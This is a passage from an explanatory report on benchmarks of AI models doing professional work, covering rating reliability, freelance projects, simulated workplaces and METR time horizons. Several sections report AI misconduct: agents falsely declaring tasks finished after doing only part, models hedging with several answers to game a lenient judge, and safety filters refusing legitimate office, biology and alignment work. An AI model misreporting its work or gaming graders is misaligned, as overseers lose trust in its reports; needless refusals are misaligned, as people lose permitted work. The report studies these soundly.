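The two measures can give opposite results. Models are improving fastest at superior work as measured by doubling time, which is 1.6 months. But the failure rate for superior work takes between 3.2 and 4.5 years to halve, longer than at either of the lower standards.

The equation also gives implausible results for long tasks. It implies that frontier models of mid-2025 would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person roughly 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. The survey provides no evidence about tasks that long, because nine-tenths of the ratings concern tasks of 25 hours or less and answers were supposed to stay within 700 words.

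Many press reports use figures from the first version of the paper, which appeared in April 2026 with about 17,000 ratings. In that version, Mertens and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months, a halving time for failures of 2.4 to 3.2 years, and a rise in success on tasks of three to four hours from about 50% to 65%. The July equation gives roughly 57% and 69% for tasks of that length. The additional ratings cut the estimated doubling time by nearly a third but the halving time by only about a tenth, which is another reason to quote the success rate instead. The gap between job families also narrowed, with legal work rising from 47% to 49.8% and installation and repair falling from 73% to 69%.

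### How reliable the ratings are

Only one person rated each answer, so nobody can tell how often a second rater would have agreed. The best available check comes from Lyu and Thompson, who also worked on the survey. They repeatedly split each occupation's raters into two random groups and compared the groups' average scores. If the ratings captured real differences in how well occupations suited AI, an occupation that scored high in one group should also have scored high in the other.

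The resulting reliability, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency), was only 0.09 for individual occupations and 0.07 for individual tasks, but 0.73 for job families. The test used a sample with about 15 ratings per occupation. The full survey has several times as many, so its averages for occupations should be steadier. Still, the ratings support conclusions about broad fields and about all tasks together, not about particular tasks, so an employer couldn't use them to identify the six in ten that AI could do reliably.

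Noise of this kind can also make a curve look flatter than it is. Suppose raters misjudged a quarter of the good answers and a quarter of the bad ones. A true fall from 84% on 15-minute tasks to 64% on eight-hour tasks would then appear as the fall from 67% to 57% that the survey found. Errors in the raters' estimates of how long tasks take would have a similar effect. Mertens and colleagues tested for this and found that the typical time estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope as steep as METR's into theirs. They did not run an equivalent test for wrong verdicts.

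To screen out careless raters, the team discarded and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected. It removed people who failed more than one of four attention checks, gave nearly identical scores to every answer, rushed through the pages or contradicted themselves. About 41% of the remaining ratings still came from people who had failed one check. The slope for these raters was almost identical to the slope for those who had failed none, so inattention probably doesn't explain the flat curve. Disagreement about what counts as usable could still explain it, because attentive raters disagree too.

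Across all models, the attentive raters' scores imply a yearly gain in log-odds of 0.41, compared with 0.34 for raters who failed a check. Careless scoring may therefore have hidden some of the models' improvement.

AI judges don't settle whether the human raters were too generous. Lyu and Thompson had 33 differently configured AI judges score about 4,500 answers, of which the workers had accepted 61.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta that gave almost everything the same score, accepted 97.9%. Claude may have detected mistakes that the workers missed, or it may have applied the "no edits" criterion too strictly. Without an independent standard, the data aren't enough to tell which. Depending on the judge, an automated test can produce almost any acceptance rate.

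The judges were better at ranking answers than at scoring them. When a worker had scored two answers to the same example differently, the best judge agreed with the worker about which was better 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical program that looked only at which words an answer contained, and had learned from other workers' ratings, agreed 64% of the time. Another program, which used only each answer's length and its place in the sequence of five, agreed 59% of the time. So raters may have responded partly to superficial features. But word choice can also reveal which model wrote an answer, and better models write better answers, so this isn't proof that the raters ignored the content.

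### What the examples leave out

The newest models in the survey date from August 2025, and none of the models could use tools or check files. Models from 2026 would almost certainly score higher. The survey is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do now. Its estimate of the rate of improvement is more useful, and Mertens and colleagues use it to project success rates to 2030.

The examples also suit language models unusually well. GPT-5, one of the models in the survey, wrote them, and the team excluded any that needed information from outside the prompt or anything other than text. Raters checked that each example was realistic, but, as in GDPval, nobody had to collect the facts first. Murray reports that Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that employers could automate today.

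The word limit matters most for long tasks. A week's work on a leadership programme was reduced to an answer of at most 700 words, which is enough for an outline but not for the course materials. One four-hour task asks for a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, which the models could only describe in text. If raters accepted a good outline as a fair answer to a long task, the models would seem to handle length better than they do, and the curve would look flatter. Mertens and colleagues reply that the limit rarely had much effect, since 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the instructions told the models to be concise and to write less than 700 words if possible, so short answers aren't evidence that the limit had little effect.

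One of the paper's examples suggests that raters did accept plans in place of finished work. A network administrator has to prepare a training session for 25 staff who are moving to a new login system, including a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The example of a bad answer has a heading for each, followed only by a line telling staff to access the guide or take the quiz, though the model wrote neither. The example of a good answer is far better on the session itself, with timings, steps for each exercise and help for a visually impaired colleague. But it also leaves out the guide and the quiz, telling the trainer only to provide a link to a concise document and send out a link to a form, so the administrator would still have to write both.

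## Whole freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* tests whether AI agents can produce the finished files that freelance clients pay for. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published it in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Agents attempted 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients, and people judged whether a client would have accepted the agents' versions. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, and by July 2026 the best score had reached 15.8%.

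### The 240 projects

The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some digital work found elsewhere online, with the creators' permission. Each project has a brief, its accompanying files and the professional's deliverable. Together, the projects took more than 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991.

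The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects, including one of 450 hours, raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, and times are missing for 16% of projects. The means work out to about $22 an hour, compared with roughly $54 for the experts in GDPval, so the agents didn't have to match unusually expensive people.

The projects lean heavily towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, architecture and audio. Music composition makes up about 6%. Some projects involve data analysis, translation, market research or contracts, but few involve the memos and spreadsheets that fill most office jobs. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients or belonging to a team and, for privacy reasons, most legal work. They also left out content writing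 and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out writing, which makes sense in a test meant to track progress on harder work, but it means that 15.8% isn't the share of freelance work that AI can do. If writing made up a fifth of a broader index and a model passed 70% of it, a score of 15.8% on the rest would become about 27% overall. Adding projects that depend on conversation with a client might lower that figure.

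The paper argues that real freelance work is much more varied than the software, research and writing that dominate earlier tests. However, it estimates the real mix by counting Upwork's job categories rather than individual jobs, and the authors note that the jobs lean more towards software than the categories do.

### How people judge the work

Three evaluators each read the brief, study the professional's deliverable and then examine the AI's. The AI's version passes if a majority judge that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

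The rating scale has no separate category for work that is acceptable but somewhat weaker than the professional's. This matters because GDPval's experts described nearly half of GPT-5's losing deliverables that way. The index's evaluators are, however, told to overlook minor flaws in the AI's work if the professional's version has the same kind of flaw.

The comparison is also not blind, because evaluators know which version is the professional's, and their training covers common faults in AI work. At launch, they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison and could stop once they found a flaw that made the deliverable unusable. Many flaws were easy to find, so the short time is less worrying than it sounds, but better deliverables will need longer inspection.

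Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' checks on the verdicts are more convincing. They re-examined every deliverable that had passed, and two of them reviewed 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no deliverable that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample that small, up to 5.8% of the rejections could still have been mistakes. If 5.8% were, the best agent's true score at launch would have been about 8%.

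The index gives no partial credit. An agent that draws an accurate floor plan but gets the 3D model wrong fails the project, even if the plan could have saved an architect a day. At launch, the agents also had instructions not to ask questions. The automation rate therefore measures how often a client could do without the freelancer altogether, and is only weak evidence of how much time a freelancer could save by using AI.

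### The scores

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, gives these results among others. The number of projects follows from each percentage.

| Model or agent | Published | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | before July 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
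| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Only four projects separated the first and last agents at launch, and the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance. If the 240 projects were a random sample from a larger pool, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. The rise from 6 projects to 38 is far too large to be due to chance.

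Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* dates the order to 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, and the return of access to 1 July. Passing 35 of 218 projects gives 16.1%, and passing 38 of 240 gives 15.8%, so Fable 5 presumably passed three of the remaining 22.

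The leaderboard has no score for any model newer than Fable 5. Models have improved since then, so the best current model would probably score above 15.8%.

Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents' deliverables with one another, and turned the results into Elo ratings. Unlike GDPval-AA, this scale includes the professionals, whose rating is fixed at 1,000. The agents tested at launch rated between 411 and 509. Newer models generally rated above older ones, even though nearly every project still failed.

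### A ring and a bathroom

The failures at launch were often crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or empty files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In 14.8% of deliverables, the files contradicted one another, for example by showing a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, a pair of Halloween advertisements and an interactive chart.

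One client wanted an engagement ring's rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced with a marquise cut (a pointed oval), and asked for an updated 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. In its account of the launch, Scale AI describes an agent's attempt at what was probably the same project. The agent ignored the client's image and sent two newly generated pictures of rings, which didn't match each other.

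By July 2026, Fable 5 could produce both the model and the pictures. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* rates its ring much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a crude rounded shape. The prongs are a small part of the picture, but a jeweller would have to redesign them before making the ring.

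Another client wanted plans for an apartment and its bathroom, and supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The client asked for three bathroom designs, each with at least three pictures, a materials board and an editable 3D file. The client also wanted six furniture layouts, plus plans of the lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes for the chosen layout. The toilet had to be wall-mounted in the place the client had marked.

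GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom that came from an image generator, along with a 3D model that was misshapen and had no surface textures. The room in the picture wasn't in any of the design files, so a client couldn't have moved its basin or measured it. Fable 5 did better, with the most accurate floor plan and most detailed 3D model of the three newest systems, but the Center says a client wouldn't accept it as finished work.

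### Better models and a better set-up

The agents of July 2026 also worked under much better conditions than those of October 2025. At launch, no agent spent more than $30 on a project, and the average was $2.34. Agents that operated a desktop had an hour by default. For the newer tests, the Center for AI Safety made several changes at once:

- It ran Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, their developers' own coding scaffolds, and added the ability to click and type in graphical programs.
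- It supplied a Linux desktop with more than 30 applications, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound, and a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one.
- It allowed up to 24 hours per project, with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5.
- It added a second agent, which inspects the deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision until it is satisfied or the money runs out.

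The Center reports that the critic improves results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, but it doesn't say by how much. It also doesn't give scores for the 2025 models in the new set-up, which would separate the two causes. An unknown part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from the new set-up. The newsletter calls the trend in the index exponential, but a single change of method partway through could produce a similar curve.

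The best evidence for the models' own contribution is the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both ran in Claude Code with the same tools and the same kind of critic, and Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but the Center raised it because Fable 5 costs more per token, so the larger budget didn't necessarily allow more work.

If Fable 5 had spent all of its larger $150 budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average of $633 for a project done by a freelancer. The true figure must be lower, because the Center set the caps so that most projects would finish below them. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the good deliverables.

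Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, which they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (cost with the cheapest successful method for each project ÷ cost with freelancers only)

The formula leaves out money spent on failures. Suppose three projects would cost $100, $200 and $700 with freelancers, and an agent costs $50 to run on each but completes only the first. Autoflation is 5%, because using the agent for that project lowers the total from $1,000 to $950. But a client who tried the agent on all three and then hired freelancers for the other two would have spent $1,050, which is 5% more than hiring freelancers for all three.

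### Why an automated judge failed

Like OpenAI, the Center tried to automate the evaluation. It built a judge from a frontier model that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated the judge on four earlier systems, adjusting a single threshold until it passed about 3% of those systems' work, in line with the 3.3% that people had passed. They then applied it to two newer models.

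| Model | Pass rate, human evaluators | Pass rate, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

That means the judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people passed 15, so the judge accepted at least 28 that people rejected. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. The Center concludes that such a judge can track which models are ahead but can't measure how much work they complete.

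The Center attributes this to the judge having to operate professional software, which is what current agents do worst. To catch the problem with GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, the judge would have to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes. A judge that can't reliably do this passes the work because the picture looks good. This weakness mattered less with older models, whose empty files and childish drawings were easy to spot.

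The calibration may also have hidden the problem, because a judge can match an overall pass rate of 3.3% while passing the wrong projects. Another possible cause is the AI critic in the new set-up. Agents revised their work until the critic approved it, which would tend to remove the faults that AI can detect and leave the ones it can't, so an AI judge would find little wrong. Testing this would require running the same models without the critic and checking whether the judge's error shrank.

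### Success and project length

When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the professional had taken, the models' pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The center chose not to give the models a time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability) because that measure assumes success falls as tasks get longer.

If success fell with project length as steeply as METR found for software tasks, the decline should have been visible. At that rate, a model that passes 16% of projects that take 11.5 hours would pass about 36% of projects a tenth as long, but only 6% of those ten times as long. The Center's finding is much closer to the MIT survey's nearly flat curve, although the survey tested short written answers.

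The Center says this is because how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI when the work is so varied. A skilled musician can transcribe a tune quickly, and a person can playtest a fast-moving game without much trouble, but current models can do neither. But they can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

Length may still matter within one kind of work. A ten-minute animation may well be harder for a model than a one-minute one, even if both are easier than transcribing music. The index is too small to show this, because its 240 projects are spread over 23 categories, or about ten in each, and even Fable 5 passed fewer than two of those ten on average.

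## Long assignments in simulated workplaces

GDPval and the MIT survey gave models nearly all the facts they needed, but in most offices somebody has to find them first. In 2026, several teams built simulated workplaces to test whether agents can find the facts themselves. The agent gets a short request and a computer full of spreadsheets, emails, chat messages and contracts, and has to work out which matter. The best scores range from about 10% on the hardest of these tests to more than 80% on the easiest.

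### Bankers, consultants and lawyers

Mercor, which recruits professionals to create tests and training data for AI developers, launched its test in January 2026. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of experienced bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers spent 5 to 10 days on each of 33 invented projects. They took roles such as partner and analyst, with one of them playing the customer, and they sent emails, did research and produced deliverables. Their files, an average of 166 per project, became the agent's workplace. The agent also had mail, chat, a calendar and office software, but no web search.

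The experts then wrote 480 tasks. One of the shortest is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings per share in its annual accounts. The division is easy, but the agent has to find the right two files and take the right number from each. Other tasks also end in a single number but require the agent to update a chain of intermediate figures first. Experts who had not written the tasks tried 96 of them and took an average of 1.37 hours per task.

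A judge model marks each answer against about four criteria that the experts considered essential, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%, but the gap could be due to chance.

Each agent attempted every task eight times, which helps show how reliable it was. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once and 13.4% every time. So it could do about an eighth of the tasks reliably, was inconsistent on nearly a quarter, and failed the rest on every attempt. If it had had the same 24% chance of passing every task, it would have passed 89% of them at least once and almost none all eight times.

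These tasks are still tidier than most office work. In 422 of the 480, the agent only has to reply with a message, and the three best models scored 5 to 7 points lower when they had to create or edit a file. Brand and Burnham judged the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, so they thought even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do the whole job. Vidgen and colleagues' own survey of 227 professionals found that core work, such as modelling and legal research, fills only 47% of their time. Meetings, messages, administration and learning take up most of the rest.

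### What changed in version 1.1

By late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 passing 75.5% of tasks, and in October Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. These scores come from a different version of the test. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, list the changes they made on 8 September:

- They kept 80 tasks per profession instead of 160, after experts had audited the tasks three times and corrected them.
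- They added facts that settle ambiguous points to the emails and documents, and told the models that such information was there to find.
- They replaced the judge with one that gives no credit for hedged answers.
- They installed more of the software packages that models try to use.

The team introduced the new judge to stop "scattergunning", its term for giving several answers to the same question. Models could gain from this because the old judge checked only whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the reply. A banker who has to choose between a mean and a median can't send the client both. Some older models lost more than 20 points under the new judge, despite instructions not to hedge.

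Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that clearer tasks raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1 scored at least 6 points higher on the new version than on the old one, which gives an idea of the size of the effect. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed the top three entries in each profession on the old version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.7% in banking and 65.4% in consulting. It was outside the top three in law, so it scored at most the third-place 66.5% there, and its average across the three professions was at most 62.5%. On the new version it scored 68.6%.

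The true gap is probably wider, because the old leaderboard ranked models by the average share of criteria they met, which can't be lower than the share of tasks they passed. By that measure, the best model in January scored 39.5%. The models clearly improved a lot on the old tasks too, but by less than comparing 24% with 75.5% suggests.

Scores on version 1.1 may not have much room to rise. In Mercor's checks, the new judge wrongly rejected 8% of the criteria that answers had met. If these errors were random, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would fail 28% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4%, so perfect answers can't fail quite that often, but the highest achievable score is probably below 100%.

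### A sales notice and six checks

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is a test of routine administrative work from Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications. Each task spans several applications, such as a customer database, an inbox and a calendar. The agent has to discover which commands each application accepts, find the company's policy and enter the correct data in each application.

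Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which a message announces that the company has closed the Meridian Corp Platform Deal, and the agent must mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The database contains three deals with almost the same name. The right one is worth €120,000, or $156,000 at the newer exchange rate of 1.30, but the exchange-rate sheet also lists an old rate of 1.10. Another sheet shows that the customer has moved from the mid-market tier to the enterprise tier.

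The rules on whom to notify are in an email that the request mentions only indirectly. News of enterprise deals goes to the executive team, and also to a second team if the customer has an urgent support case open. There is such a case, but it is in the parent company's record.

A program then checks six things, without using the agent's own account of what it did. The right deal must be marked as won, and both teams must have an email with the correct details. The other three checks confirm that three wrong teams received no notice, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone.

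In April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of these workflows, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported scores of 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model from July, and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. By early December, the best scores by department ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing marking

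AutomationBench and APEX-Agents give no credit for a task unless the agent meets every criterion. If a task has 20 independent criteria, an agent that meets each one 95% of the time would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 98%, it would pass 67% of the time.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Passes all 4 | Passes all 20 | Passes at least 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 12% | 39% |
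| 95% | 81% | 36% | 74% |
| 98% | 92% | 67% | 94% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 98% |

Small gains in accuracy can therefore produce large jumps in the score. If every AutomationBench task had six independent checks, raising the success rate on each check from about 75% to 86% would be enough to raise the score from 18.1% to 41.4%. The score also depends on the number of criteria, so a low score may mean only that the rubric is long.

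In real tasks, criteria tend to be met or missed together. An agent that opens the wrong spreadsheet will fail several at once, while one that interprets the task correctly will tend to meet them all. In January, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria in APEX-Agents on average and passed 24% of the tasks. If the criteria had been independent, it would have passed roughly 11%, even allowing for the many tasks with only one or two criteria. The formula illustrates how strict marking works, but it can't convert the share of criteria met into the share of tasks passed.

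Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a variant of AutomationBench that measures the share of objectives an agent completes, provided that it breaks no rules. GPT-5.5 scored 42.1% in July, more than twice what the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored under Zapier's strict rule.

The better rule depends on the work. Sending a confidential notice to the wrong team is a failure even if the other five checks pass, and an agent that runs unattended has nobody to correct it. But strict marking also gives a market analysis that omits one required comparison the same score as an empty file, though a colleague may need only ten minutes to fix it.

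### Agents' Last Exam: 34% or 59%

The difference between strict marking and partial credit also explains a confusing set of figures from a test led by the University of California, Berkeley. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) had more than 250 experts upload past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The test launched with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Agents work on a virtual computer with the software that professionals in the field use, and most tasks require both clicking through programs and writing code.

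Programs, rather than people or judge models, mark the results against hidden reference files. This avoids the disagreements among graders that affect GDPval, but it restricts what the test can include. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to reproduce an existing game exactly but reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, which has no checkable answer but is closer to much professional work.

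In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that agents could complete about one task in four. Two months later, OpenAI announced a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. According to the *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the test, that score is an average with partial credit, and GPT-6 Astra fully completed 34.2% of the tasks. The July figure comparable to 59.3% is the 53.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in ACTION's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*.

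The tasks have changed since then. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* uses 122 public tasks, while the earlier leaderboard had 147.

| Model | Tasks | Fully completed | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 147 | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 147 | 38.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 122 (v1.1) | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 122 (v1.1) | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 122 (v1.1) | 43.4% | 71.6% |
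| Gemini 4 Carbon | 122 (v1.1) | 45.9% | 77.4% |

The same GPT-6 Astra model's full-completion rate was 8 points higher on the new version than on the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the new version is lower than the 53.6% OpenAI had reported, which suggests that the new version isn't easier for every model, although OpenAI may have used different settings. Comparing scores across the two versions is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

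On the 147 tasks, GPT-6 Astra took about an hour and cost roughly $7.50 per task, or $22 for each task it fully completed. That is far less than days of a professional's time would cost, though it excludes the cost of checking which third of the results are right. Many of the tasks are far from ordinary office work. Of the 122 in version 1.1, only 19 concern business and finance and 2 are legal, while most of the others are in engineering, medicine, science and visual media.

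### Two thousand files and 25,000 messages

The AA-Briefcase test has fewer tasks but a much messier workplace. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Together they contain nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. The sources often contradict one another. Agents have to produce 91 deliverables in total, such as financial models and board presentations.

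At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Models do each task in a separate run and don't have to build on their own earlier work, although Artificial Analysis calls these multi-week projects. Claude Opus 4.8, which came second, took about 24 minutes per task.

Artificial Analysis also worked out how many files a model would have to read to meet each criterion. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that needed nothing beyond the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Searching for facts makes the work harder, but these models failed about 45% of the criteria even when they had nothing to find, so the volume of files can't be the main cause of low scores in simulated workplaces.

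The 3% figure dates from June, and models released since then would probably do better. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with a rating of 1811, 158 points above Claude Opus 5 from July. These ratings combine the share of criteria met with comparisons between models' deliverables, so they don't translate into a share of tasks completed.

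### A missed tax deadline

A correct deliverable can still be poor advice. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from October, includes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She wants to know whether it would be better for tax to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Americans can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

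GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that both dates would qualify. But in all five attempts, it didn't mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if she delayed long enough. Claude Opus included this deadline in all five of its attempts. Anna hadn't asked about the deadline, but a good adviser would have told her.

In another assignment, Claude Opus told a separating couple, without checking, that they weren't legally married, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that assumption.

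The test has 50 assignments with a median of 30 files each. In one, the owner of a silo-services company believes that it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews lists work in five states, which may create tax obligations in each. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. With 20 criteria, that would allow one miss and could double the pass rate compared with requiring all of them. Even so, the highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of it, too close to rank the three with confidence.

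### GDPx and its zeros

Scores are similarly low on GDPx, which Kan and colleagues published in November 2026 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes the finance setting, in which a private equity fund buys roughly 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to search about 2,000 files, much as a junior associate would, and has up to eight hours.

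Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that the total averages all 11 fields equally, and that some fields use pass-or-fail marking and others a continuous score, so the 12% isn't quite a share of tasks completed.

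The zeros mean only that no model could do the particular assignments that GDPx's suppliers wrote, to the standard they set. Models did better on other legal tests. Gemini 4 Argon passed 46% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's own test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% on the law tasks in the first version of APEX-Agents.

Safety filters also affect the ranking. Developers use them to block some requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they sometimes stop legitimate work in the same fields. Without the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, GPT-6 Astra moves into first place, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtake Gemini 4 Carbon. Filters can block office work too. On AutomationBench, Claude Fable 5.1's filter refused steps so often that Claude Opus 5 had to help with about 40% of tasks. A score lowered by refusals is relevant to customers who would face the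 same ones, but it understates what the model could do without them.

Tamindir notes that the 14 start-ups that wrote the GDPx tasks sell training data to AI companies. Surge AI also sells training data, and Mercor licenses more than 50,000 tasks. Such companies have a reason to write hard tasks, because they benefit when a test reveals a weakness that their data might fix. Mercor's experts, for instance, could try their tasks on leading models and revise them while writing. Developers may also buy training tasks that resemble the test, which could raise scores faster than performance on other work. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and Mercor has published its tasks and marking criteria. But these concerns are a good reason to give more weight to a model's improvement on an unchanged test than to its score.

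### How errors change as models improve

In AA-Briefcase, weaker models most often failed by overlooking relevant files, submitting unusable deliverables or submitting nothing. Stronger models more often missed a requirement, sometimes one hidden across several files. Unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common in both groups.

APEX-Agents shows a similar change. In January, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ran out of steps in 29.8% of its attempts, often because it was repeating itself. Among the commercial models, no more than 3.2% of attempts ended that way. A common problem on version 1.1 was that a model looked for clarifying information in one attempt but not in the next. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the emails and chats in only about 15% of its attempts, although it did considerably better when it searched. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of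 the leading models, but it passed only 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts.

This makes checking harder. Anyone can see that a file is empty, but to notice the missing deadline in Anna's advice, a reviewer has to know the tax rule and think of applying it. Reviews like those by GDPval's experts may therefore not get much faster as errors become rarer, because the remaining errors take more skill to find.

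An agent's own report is an unreliable guide to whether it finished the task. Zapier found that earlier models had wrongly declared the task finished in 72% of the failures by a Claude Opus model, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by a Gemini model. Sometimes the agent had processed only the first few items on a list and then written a summary as if it had done them all.

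## How long a task models can complete: the record in software

Running code is often enough to show whether it works, so software tests depend less on an agent's own account of its work, or on a reader's taste, than tests in most other fields. The best-known record comes from the research group METR, which tracks the length of task that each leading model can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes.

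### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, because the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, one of the longer tasks, takes eight hours.

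The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people do each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the length.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, relating its chance of success to the length of the task.
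4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 1/2), and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is always shorter than *h*.

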